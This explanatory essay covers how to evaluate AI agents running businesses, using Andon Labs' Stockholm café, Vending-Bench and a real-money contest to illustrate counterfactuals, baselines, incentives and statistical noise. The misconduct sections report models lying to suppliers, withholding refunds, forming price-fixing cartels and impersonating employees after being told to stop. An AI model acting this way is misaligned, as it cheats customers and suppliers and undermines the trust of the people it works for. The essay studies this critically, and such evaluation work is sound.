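# Judging an AI's performance as executive, strategist or adviser when there is nothing to compare it with

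## Why good results do not show good management

Companies and research groups have begun to give AI systems jobs that managers hold, such as running a shop, setting a firm's strategy or advising the person who decides. Judging whether a system does its job well requires knowing what effect it had. But a firm's profit also depends on its market, staff and luck, and nobody can run the same firm through the same months twice, once with the AI and once without. Company boards face the same problem when they judge a chief executive, and governments face it when they ask whether a training scheme got jobs for people who would not have found them anyway. Economists, evaluators of public programmes and, more recently, designers of tests for AI agents have developed partial solutions.

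A *model* is the trained AI system itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as email, payments and databases. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

### A café in Stockholm

In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent in charge of it. The agent, nicknamed Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026), the company told the agent to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. The agent arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas, who make the coffee and receive its messages over Slack. The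 café opened in mid-April.

The AI was weak at managing stock. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the AI's first orders, which included 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and 6,000 napkins.

In May the press reached opposite verdicts on the same few weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* based its verdict on sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in the first fortnight. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, said the agent was driving the café out of business, because it had sales of $5,700 but had used more than $16,000 of its budget. The figures are compatible, because PYMNTS looked at revenue and Landymore at the bank balance, and much of the spending was on one-time setup, as Brooks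 noted. Neither had a figure for what a new café in that neighbourhood takes in or spends in its first month under an ordinary manager.

Around the beginning of June Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, put the loss under Gemini at about $6,000 before fixed costs: the agent had spent some $15,000 with suppliers and brought in $9,000. After the change the line on his chart of cumulative profit turned modestly upward, though it stayed well below zero. (A screen in the café tracked the whole bank balance and so looked far worse. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), an account of a visit in June, records a fall from 300,000 kronor to 18,486, or about $26,000 lost.)

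Petersson himself warned that changing conditions made it difficult to compare GPT-5.5 with Gemini, so GPT-5.5's seemingly better results do not show that it is the better café manager. Gemini had run the café while newspapers were writing about it, and GPT-5.5 inherited a different situation. The Tico Times' *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run Entirely by AI* (2026) reported between 50 and 80 customers a day in the opening week. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days by mid-November. On many of those days, the café's token costs (the fees for using the model) matched or exceeded its revenue. A fall of that size could come from fading novelty, the Swedish autumn, empty shelves or bad decisions, and two counts seven months apart cannot separate these causes.

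People on the spot noticed differences in how the agent behaved. The barista told Nextgov/FCW that it had been flexible in its early days, but that since the switch it checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns, although there were none that day and the agent had not ordered any. Petersson described Gemini telling a customer how to get a barista to apply a 99% discount that the customer only claimed to have, and GPT-5.5 refusing to give anything free to an influencer who offered promotion to 17,000 followers. We learn more about the two models from these details than from the profit figure, but they don't settle which model managed better. Refusing the influencer, for example, may have saved the café the price of a coffee or lost it a week of new customers.

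### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians have a notation for the missing piece, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Take one organisation over one period. Write Y(1) for the result it would have with the AI in charge, and Y(0) for the result it would have under the alternative, say a human manager. These are the organisation's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the AI is the difference between them:

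effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Both numbers belong to the same organisation in the same months, with the same street outside and the same weather. The accounts contain only one of them. If D equals 1 when the AI is in charge and 0 when it is not, the result on the books is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

and whichever term D multiplies by zero disappears. The outcome that disappears is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened to the same organisation over the same period under a different decision-maker or decision. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". More data about the café as it was, however detailed, will not contain the café as it would have been.

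An invented example shows how misleading a company's accounts can be. A company owns two coffee kiosks at railway stations, each with a human manager and a profit of $40,000 a year. One station is about to gain a new commuter line, and the other is about to lose half its trains. The table shows how each kiosk would do next year under an AI and under its current manager.

| Kiosk | Profit last year | Next year with the AI, Y(1) | Next year with the human, Y(0) | Change on last year if the AI runs it | Effect of the AI |
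|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing station | $40,000 | $52,000 | $60,000 | +$12,000 | −$8,000 |
| Shrinking station | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | −$15,000 | +$10,000 |

At the growing station, the new commuters would have added $20,000 to profit if nobody had changed anything. The AI orders milk too late and runs out on the busiest mornings, which costs $8,000. Profit still rises by $12,000, and the owner, who can't see that it would have reached $60,000, congratulates the AI on a 30% improvement. At the shrinking station, the AI cuts orders quickly as train service declines and saves $10,000 that the human manager would have wasted, but the owner still sees profit fall by more than a third.

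Comparing the kiosks with each other can be more misleading than comparing each with its own past. Suppose the owner tries the AI only at the growing station, where there is money to cover mistakes, and leaves the human in charge at the other. The AI's kiosk earns $52,000 and the human's earns $15,000, so the AI appears to add $37,000 a year, although it did $8,000 of harm there. The station's growth is a *confounder* because it affects both who is in charge and how much the kiosk earns, which distorts the comparison.

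At the café the same trouble arises over time. The gap between monthly profit under Gemini in the spring and under GPT-5.5 in June splits into two parts:

Y(GPT, June) − Y(Gemini, spring) = [Y(GPT, June) − Y(Gemini, June)] + [Y(Gemini, June) − Y(Gemini, spring)]

Andon Labs wants to know the effect of the switch, which is what GPT-5.5 earned in June minus what Gemini would have earned that month. The rest of the change in earnings from spring to June is drift, the change that would have happened even if Gemini had stayed. Since we can't observe what Gemini would have earned in June, the chart shows the total change but not how much came from the switch and how much from drift.

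The drift could favor either manager. Curious newspaper readers would have stopped coming under any manager, which makes the chart unfair to GPT-5.5. Opening costs make it unfair to Gemini, because only the first manager of a shop has to fill its shelves. Napkins that Gemini paid for in April may still have been in use in June, although Gemini may also have bought more in the meantime. A member of Andon Labs' staff told Brooks that the agent forgot its past orders once they fell outside its context window, the stretch of text a model can work with at one time. Gemini's line dropped steeply in mid-April, about when the café opened, and fluctuated afterwards. Opening costs may therefore well be the larger distortion, in which case the improvement under GPT-5.5 is less impressive than it looks, but this is a guess from the shape of one line.

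Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to find a case where the missing outcome is safe to assume. Someone who flips a switch and sees a lamp light up can conclude that the switch caused it, because a lamp left alone stays dark (*temporal stability*) and earlier flips have no lasting effect on it (*causal transience*). The café meets neither condition. Demand changed from month to month, and Gemini left behind stock, staff and whatever reputation the café had acquired, all of which could affect later results.

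The other way is to estimate the average effect over many organisations instead of the effect on one. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and each average can come from a different group of organisations, provided that who gets the AI does not depend on how well each organisation was going to do. Tossing a coin for each organisation ensures this. However, this method requires many cafés, and the owner of any particular café learns only what happened to cafés in general.

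### The choice of baseline

Y(0) is undefined until someone specifies the alternative, called the *baseline*. Possible baselines for an AI manager include a human manager, another model, a fixed rule such as "reorder whatever sold last week", and no action. The same record can look good or bad depending on which baseline is used.

One clear example is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which each model invents businesses and runs them with real money, and the model with the highest profit wins. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of a round that began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It had made no sales and had spent only $65 per business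 on advertising.

GPT-6.2 Astra did well compared with either of the other models, but it ended with $89 less than if the $1,000 had stayed in the bank. Both statements are true because each subtracts a different Y(0) from the same Y(1). The ranking should matter to a customer who has already decided to let some AI run a business, while anyone still deciding whether to start should consider the $89. The ranking doesn't show whether a person with the same money and the same 77 hours would have done any better.

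Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar split when it judged models against its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the institute tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. A model can be the best of those tested and still fall below the standard for an employee, and a headline could report either fact without the other.

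The fixed rule is the baseline people most often forget, and it can be the hardest to beat because it costs so little to run. Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, which a succession of Claude models ran from March 2026. According to the dashboard that Petersson showed, the shop had taken in $17,194 by 22 June and spent $15,744 on tokens, which left $1,450 to cover goods, rent and wages. A rule that reorders last week's bestsellers uses no tokens, so it would have beaten the agents over those sixteen weeks if it had made more than $1,450 in profit on the goods it sold. But the rule could not have advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired them, as the agent did. A sensible baseline for the shop might be a human who sets it up and a rule that runs it afterwards.

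Publicity makes a human manager an especially awkward baseline for the Stockholm café. Some of the early customers came to see an AI run a café and would not have come if a human had managed it. Their business is a real effect of putting the AI in charge, but it has nothing to do with how well the AI manages, and it would shrink as more cafés did the same. Swapping one model for another raises a smaller version of this problem, because a forgotten order may be caused by the model or by the memory that the harness provides. Another model is a usable baseline only if the harness stays the same.

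### Executive, strategist and adviser

The alternative to compare against also depends on the job. An AI *executive*, such as the café's agent, places orders, sets prices and pays bills itself. It makes many small decisions, and most show their results within days, so an evaluator has some evidence even when the overall profit is ambiguous. The natural baseline is a person or another system doing the same job.

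A *strategist* may make only a handful of choices in several years, such as which market to enter or what kind of business to be, and by the time the results of one arrive, much else about the firm has changed. In Stockholm, Andon Labs made the largest strategic choice itself when it leased a café in a residential district before bringing in the agent. If no café could have covered its costs at that address, the people who chose it are partly responsible for the agent's losses. The models in the contest picked their own businesses, so their results depend on the quality of both the idea and its execution.

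An *adviser* works only through a person, who may ignore the advice. Its effect is the result when the person has the adviser minus the result when the same person decides alone, which can be zero even when the advice is good. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI about ten decisions and receives ten excellent recommendations. The owner follows four, but had already planned to do three of them, so the adviser has changed one decision. If that change was worth $500, the adviser's effect is $500, however much the other nine recommendations would have been worth to someone who needed and followed them. An owner who reliably spots bad advice can also make a poor adviser look harmless. An evaluator therefore has to say whether they are judging the advice or the adviser and person together, because a method that measures one may not measure the other.

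The roles overlap in practice. At the café, the barista sometimes advised the AI. He asked for a sandwich fridge, and the AI bought a cheaper cold plate. He later pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and the AI agreed to stop. Any money this saved appears in the accounts as the AI's result, but some of it should not count towards the *manager effect*, the part of an organisation's results that is due to whoever runs it.

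### Why the missing outcome is hard to supply

The most obvious obstacle is that each organisation has only one history, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". A simulated business can be reproduced, unlike a real one, but the model may behave differently because it recognises the simulation. Petersson's company now tries to combine the two by replaying real records in simulation. An agent inside the business is no better able to see what did not happen. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 argued that they were the best ones because there were no sales outside them.

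People nearly always have reasons for choosing a manager, and those reasons introduce confounders. Andon Labs, for example, replaced Gemini after the model lost money and proved easy to fool. Firms often change managers after a bad stretch. Part of a bad stretch is bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so a business can recover after the change even when the new manager is no better than the old one.

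Luck affects results more when the numbers are small. If a café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, one office ordering a dozen coffees more than doubles a day's sales, and a few such orders in June could turn the profit trend upward even if the model did nothing to bring them in.

When results are delayed, a decision's costs may fall under one manager and its benefits under another. Gemini arranged permits and suppliers, and GPT-5.5 then used them. If Andon Labs had judged Gemini in the first fortnight, revenue would have looked promising, but the bank balance would have reflected spending that might take a year to pay back. No evaluation date is right in itself, and an agent that knows when the evaluation ends has a reason to put off repairs until afterwards.

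Last, the goal may be too vague for any result to count as a success or a failure. The instructions in Stockholm called for profit and friendliness but didn't specify how much of one the agent should give up for the other. When the reporter from Nextgov/FCW asked the agent whether it wanted to make tons of money, it replied that the café had to earn enough to survive but that it did not want to chase profit greedily. That reading of its instructions is defensible, but it would excuse a lot of lost revenue. Andon Labs told readers that the café was not a commercial venture and existed to bring out the ways in which AI agents fail. By that standard, even the agent's misconduct counts as a success for the café. PYMNTS recounts that the agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, did it again under a colleague's. Willison objects to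 the experiment because it took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part, such as the police officers who had to send back a seating plan for a street the agent had never seen. The $6,000 does not account for their time, which should also count against the agent's management.

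## What to count as success

Even if an evaluator could see how the café in Stockholm would have done without the AI, they would still have to decide whether to compare the money in the bank, the number of regular customers or how closely the agent followed its instructions. For a narrow job such as sorting parcels, an employer can settle this in advance. But a manager also decides what to pursue, for example whether to expand or to close, and any measure the owner fixes beforehand favours some of those choices before anyone knows whether they are wise.

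### What each measure leaves out

A year's profit, the obvious measure of success, reveals little about the state in which a manager leaves the business. Accountants write down a coffee machine on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone services it, so a manager who skips the servicing shows a higher profit this year and leaves the repair bill to a successor. Judging managers on profit over short periods also rewards doing nothing. In Andon Labs' real-money contest, an AI-run business called Exhibit Volume made no sales and lost $18, while Same Day Funeral Programs found two customers and lost $503. The second may still be the better business, since most new firms have to spend money before they earn any.

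Cash is harder to dispute, because nobody has to estimate what a machine is worth. But a bank balance rises when the manager delays paying a supplier and falls when the rent is paid. The balance of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 between March and June 2026. The dashboard Petersson showed needed a note explaining that the larger drop was rent and unrelated to the model.

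A manager can grow a business by selling below cost or by spending all its income. Andon Labs also runs four radio stations with AI presenters, and by late June the one run by Claude had roughly 60% of the listeners. Petersson reported that Claude spent the station's income almost at once, partly on new songs, and he saw little sign of long-term investment.

In principle, a firm's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. But a café has no share price, and a listed firm's price also moves with interest rates and the whole market. If investors expect a new manager to do well, the price rises on the day of the appointment, and good results later may not move it. Investors also can't account for a well-hidden fraud, so it raises the price until someone finds it.

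The remaining option is to judge the AI by what its owner wants. A vague mandate like the café's gives little basis for doing so, and even a precise one omits whatever its author forgot. The owner's satisfaction can cover things that nobody wrote down, but owners get much of their information from the manager, so an AI that writes fluent, cheerful reports could keep its owner happy for months while the stock spoils.

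Choosing one number still has advantages. An evaluator with six measures can pick the flattering one after the fact, and people trust a measure more when they can see why it moved. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who generally preferred simple measures to elaborate ones for this reason. But a clear measure is also easier for the manager to target.

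### What rewarding one number does to the rest of the job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered what happens when a human worker's job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity and writing. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more pieces but ruin the machines.

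In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured task. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus is then

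α = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + R)

where R is an allowance for risk, which grows with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. (In the paper's notation k is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.) Suppose an extra hour of selling brings a shop $30, but makes the worker skip half an hour of maintenance worth $80 an hour. The top line is 30 − 0.5 × 80 = −10, so the shop should pay no bonus for sales, even if it can count them perfectly.

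Holmström and Milgrom also proved a stronger result. If a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, and the worker can move effort freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, a fixed wage beats any bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit bonus for much the same work. Franchisees also own the future value of the outlet, which gives them a reason to look after it. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay for performance towards jobs with many tasks and the non-financial ways firms steer them.

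An AI receives no wage and doesn't tire, so the argument needs adapting. Its attention is still limited, because each email it answers uses steps and tokens. Often the conflict is more direct than in the economic model, because refunding a customer a dollar reduces the balance by a dollar. An instruction to maximise one number gives everything else a weight of zero. The unmeasured parts of the job then depend on habits the AI learned in training, much as a fixed wage depends on people who will do decent work without a bonus.

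Those habits may weaken under pressure. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. It found that the need to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available ways to recover them were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web.

### Misconduct behind good scores

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, comes close to a direct test of what an agent does when only one number counts. *Vending-Bench 2* reproduces the instructions, in which the agent is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance after a year. It isn't told to lie or collude, but it can email suppliers, customers and, in the multiplayer Arena version, the other sellers.

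Andon Labs noticed misconduct while testing Claude Opus 4.6, according to Petersson, though it had not set out to study it. The model had promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned towards not paying because "every dollar counts". Later models went further. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at the company, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

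In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models in six solo runs each. The table shows their average balances and the conduct described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also includes GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer at the time.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
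| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

None of the three new models colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. But Opus 5.5 still lied in negotiations. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked for $1.00 but failed to get it. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

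So a lie can make money, but nobody could infer from the balances who had lied, because the model that earned the most was honest and the one that earned the least was not. It is just as risky to use a drop in score to measure how much honesty reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Its better conduct might seem to explain the lower earnings, but Petersson attributed them to Anthropic's removal of a part of the model's training that was meant to develop business skills.

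Counting misconduct takes judgement too. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule keeps honest mistakes out of the count, but it probably misses some lies. Broken agreements are harder to classify. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it. That was dishonest towards the other sellers, but customers paid less than if it had kept to the minimum.

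### Deductions, limits and separate scores

An evaluator who has found misconduct can subtract something from the agent's score, disqualify the agent, or report its conduct separately.

A deduction keeps the result in one number and can be proportionate to the harm, but an agent that earns enough can afford to misbehave. If deductions came to $100 per lie, GPT-6 Sol could tell 51 more lies than Opus 5.5 and still finish ahead. If misconduct gains the agent g, and the evaluator catches it with probability p and deducts d, the misconduct is profitable on average whenever g > p × d. When the evaluator catches one withheld refund in ten, the deduction for keeping $3.50 has to exceed $35 to make withholding unprofitable.

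If an offence crosses a disqualifying limit, no amount of profit makes up for it. Holmström and Milgrom give this approach some support, since they found that firms use constraints in place of rewards when they can't measure performance well. But the limit is hard to place. A rule against any lie to a supplier would have disqualified all three of the September models, so it couldn't have distinguished between them. It would also treat a rare lapse like a habit, since a model with a 5% chance of lying in any one run has a 26% chance of lying at least once in six runs. And a limit does not reduce the agent's incentive to commit offences that fall below it.

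A separate score preserves the most information. It would show Opus 4.8 as the better-behaved model and the weaker trader, and leave the owner to decide which matters more. Readers may ignore it, though. Andon Labs describes misconduct at length in its blog posts, but its leaderboard ranks models by money alone.

These methods suit different offences. Unpaid refunds and goods the agent kept without paying for are debts, so correct accounting should take them off the balance before anyone discusses penalties. Price-fixing is illegal, and few owners could accept it at any profit, so a limit makes sense. For lies in negotiation, a separate score seems the best of the three methods because degree and frequency matter.

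### Results that arrive years later

Some of the damage from misconduct or neglect appears only after several years, as do the benefits of a good strategy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to estimate such effects early. It combines an experiment, in which only early results are available, with older records that contain both early and final results. The analyst first uses the older records to predict the final result Y from the early results S and the organisation's starting characteristics X:

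μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst then calculates it for every organisation in the experiment and compares the averages for those with and without the AI.

A café chain might assign an AI manager to some of its cafés at random to estimate the effect on five-year profit. In this example, the chain's old records show that each extra $1,000 of profit in the first six months was associated with $6,000 more profit over five years, and each extra 100 regular customers with $10,000 more. If the AI raises six-month profit by $2,000 and adds 50 regulars, the estimated effect is 2 × $6,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $17,000.

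Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three others. The estimate from six quarters of data came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, and its standard errors were 35% smaller. In a business setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months and found the two estimates indistinguishable after the first month. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably beat existing practice.

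The method depends most on the *surrogacy* assumption, which is that the AI affects the final result only through the early results. If this holds, an analyst who knows the early results and the starting characteristics can predict the final result just as well without knowing whether the AI was in charge. The method also assumes that the experiment is free of confounders and that early results predict final ones in the same way in both sets of records. The analyst cannot tell from the data the method uses whether these assumptions hold.

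A manager can break the surrogacy assumption by improving the early signs in ways that harm the later result. Suppose the AI earns its extra $2,000 by refusing refunds and not servicing the coffee machines, and the number of regulars has not yet changed after six months. Past managers who earned an extra $2,000 did it by ordering better, so the index predicts a gain of $12,000. In the second year the café pays $5,000 for a new machine and loses customers worth $10,000, so the true effect is a loss of $13,000.

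Sigerson and colleagues describe a reversal of this kind in an experiment at Facebook, which removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Athey and colleagues, who also use clickbait as an example, recommend combining several early measures, such as clicks and time spent on a website. The café chain could likewise add refund complaints and service records to its index. But if the manager's score depends on the index, Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies again, and the manager will shift effort to whichever early results the index still rewards too much.

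How often this happens is uncertain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, found that conclusions from 14 days of data at Netflix agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time, although the surrogate index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data supported. The workshop's participants also thought that effects seldom change sign. But they named exceptions that a manager under pressure for quick results might well choose, such as pressing a game's players to spend until they leave. They also warned that early measures can mislead after radical changes, and handing a business to an AI is a radical change.

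Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. Building one for AI managers would require businesses that AIs have run for years, and Andon Labs' shop and café both opened only in 2026.

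## How much of a result is luck

An evaluator with a sound measure and a sensible baseline still has to ask whether the same manager would do as well a second time. A café's profit varies from year to year under the same manager, and a short record may reflect little more than that variation.

### The arithmetic of a track record

Suppose a manager earns on average *a* dollars a year more than the baseline, and the yearly figure varies around that average with a standard deviation of *s*, roughly the typical distance of one year from the average. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the average over T years typically misses the true advantage by only s/√T. The economist Cochrane applies the same formula to investment funds: if funds' average returns differ by more than luck of this size allows, some of the managers have skill. By convention, an average counts as distinguishable from zero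 when it is at least 1.96 times this error, because luck alone produces one that large, in either direction, only one time in twenty. If r stands for a/s, the years needed are

T = (1.96 / r)²

Suppose an AI running a café earns on average $10,000 a year more than a human would, and that difference has a standard deviation of $20,000 from year to year. The ratio of the two, r, is 0.5, and distinguishing the advantage from luck at the 95% confidence level takes (1.96/r)² years, or about 15. It would take four years if r were 1, and 61 if r were 0.25. Even then, the test would miss the advantage about half the time, because the measured average falls below the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, 1.96 must be replaced with 2.8, which raises the 15 years to 31.

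Checking the books more often doesn't help. A month contains a twelfth of the yearly advantage but more than a quarter of the yearly variation (1/√12), so the evaluator needs about 184 months, which is 15 years again. Watching 15 cafés for one year gives as much evidence as watching one café for 15 years, but only if the cafés' luck is independent, which it won't be if they all have the same wet summer. A company is unlikely to use the same AI model for 15 years (the café in Stockholm changed models after about six weeks), but it can put one model in charge of 15 cafés at once, which it can't do with a human manager.

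### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, the real-money contest in which three models started five businesses each, took the parallel route. Andon Labs published the result of every business:

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
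| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

Astra lost $113 less per business than Claude. But results also varied widely among each model's businesses, and Astra's worst lost 14 times as much as its best.

A *permutation test* shows how easily luck could produce the gap between Astra and Claude. If the choice of model made no difference, the ten losses would have been the same whichever model produced them, and every way of dividing them into two groups of five would have been equally likely. There are 252 ways to assign five of the losses to Astra and five to Claude. For each, the analyst calculates the two averages and the gap between them. If the $254 and $503 losses change places, for example, Astra's average becomes $139 and Claude's $153, and the gap shrinks to $14.

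Astra leads by at least the real gap in 32 of the 252 divisions, and Claude does in another 32. The share of divisions with a gap at least as large in either direction is the *p-value*, here 64/252, or about 0.25. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better at avoiding losses, though it doesn't show that the two are equal. If the averages and the variation stayed the same, the gap would pass the usual threshold with about 12 businesses per model, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 24.

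The same test gives a p-value of 0.60 for Claude against Gemini, and 0.016 for Astra against Gemini, where only 4 of the 252 divisions match the real gap. Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one gap looks significant by luck. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by three, which brings the last to just under 0.05. The contest therefore offers some evidence that Astra lost less than Gemini, but it can't show where Claude ranks. The p-values may also be too low, because the test treats each model's five businesses as independent. If a model made the same mistake in all five, such as a poor choice of advertising, its results give less information than five independent ones would.

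Four of Claude's businesses sold something and none of Astra's did. If the model made no difference, all four would fall on one side in only 12 of the 252 possible divisions of the businesses between the two models, a p-value just under 0.05. The evidence that Claude sells more is therefore stronger than the evidence that Astra loses less, although anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results should discount the sales result somewhat.

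### What the ranking counts

Doing nothing would have beaten all fifteen businesses, and Andon Labs said Astra had worked this out. The company added that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Faisal reports that Astra also turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor, because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Crediting Astra with good judgement because it lost least would be *outcome bias*, the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out.

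Claude's figures imply that it spent about $155 per sale and took in $63. The contest lasted 77 hours, which was too short to show whether the cost per sale would fall as the model learned which advertisements worked, or whether customers would come back or ask for refunds. It was also too short to show the effect of the season. A business called Santa Picked Up, launched on 30 November, has a few good weeks and then none until the next winter.

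Claude's conversion rate is firmer evidence than its profits. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, and Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at 4%. A seller with a 4% rate would make 11 or fewer sales from that many clicks less than one time in a thousand. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though part of the reason for it may be that Claude's shops were three days old and had no reputation.

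The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish and which could easily change the order. In a similar test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours and $300 each. Together they used around $2,800 of computing, or about $400 each, and spent only $360 on everything else. If Astra's computing cost $113 more per business than Claude's, its lead over Claude would disappear.

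### Fund managers with no skill

Finance has much longer records. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) examined 3,156 American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. It estimated each fund's *alpha*, the average return beyond what a passive portfolio would have earned with the same exposure to the market, to small companies and to shares that were cheap relative to the company's book value. Using the passive portfolio as a baseline avoids crediting managers for owning shares while the whole market rose.

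About 30% of the funds had a positive alpha after costs. To find out how many would have had one by luck, Fama and French simulated histories in which every fund's true alpha was zero. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which removed the average advantage but kept the ups and downs. Then they drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, with repeats allowed, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They used the same months for every fund, so funds that had risen and fallen together still did. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the real ranking of funds with the simulated ones. They ranked funds by alpha divided by its standard error (the typical error in the estimate) so that funds with erratic returns would not dominate the top.

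Funds around the 90th percentile beat the passive portfolio by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Yet in about nine out of ten simulations, the fund at that rank did even better. The simulations assumed a true alpha of zero after costs, which means that each manager had just enough skill to earn back the fund's expenses. Most real managers apparently had less. Only the top 2% or 3% of funds did about as well as the simulated funds at the same rank, and even among these, Fama and French could not tell good managers from bad ones who had been very lucky.

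Skill did appear once they added the expenses back. The best funds then did better than luck alone would explain, and the worst did worse. The results were consistent with true alphas that vary between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. But the standard error of a single fund's alpha averaged 3.4% a year, nearly three times as much. At that level of noise, a manager with a real advantage of 1.25% a year would need a record of roughly 260 years to distinguish that advantage from zero.

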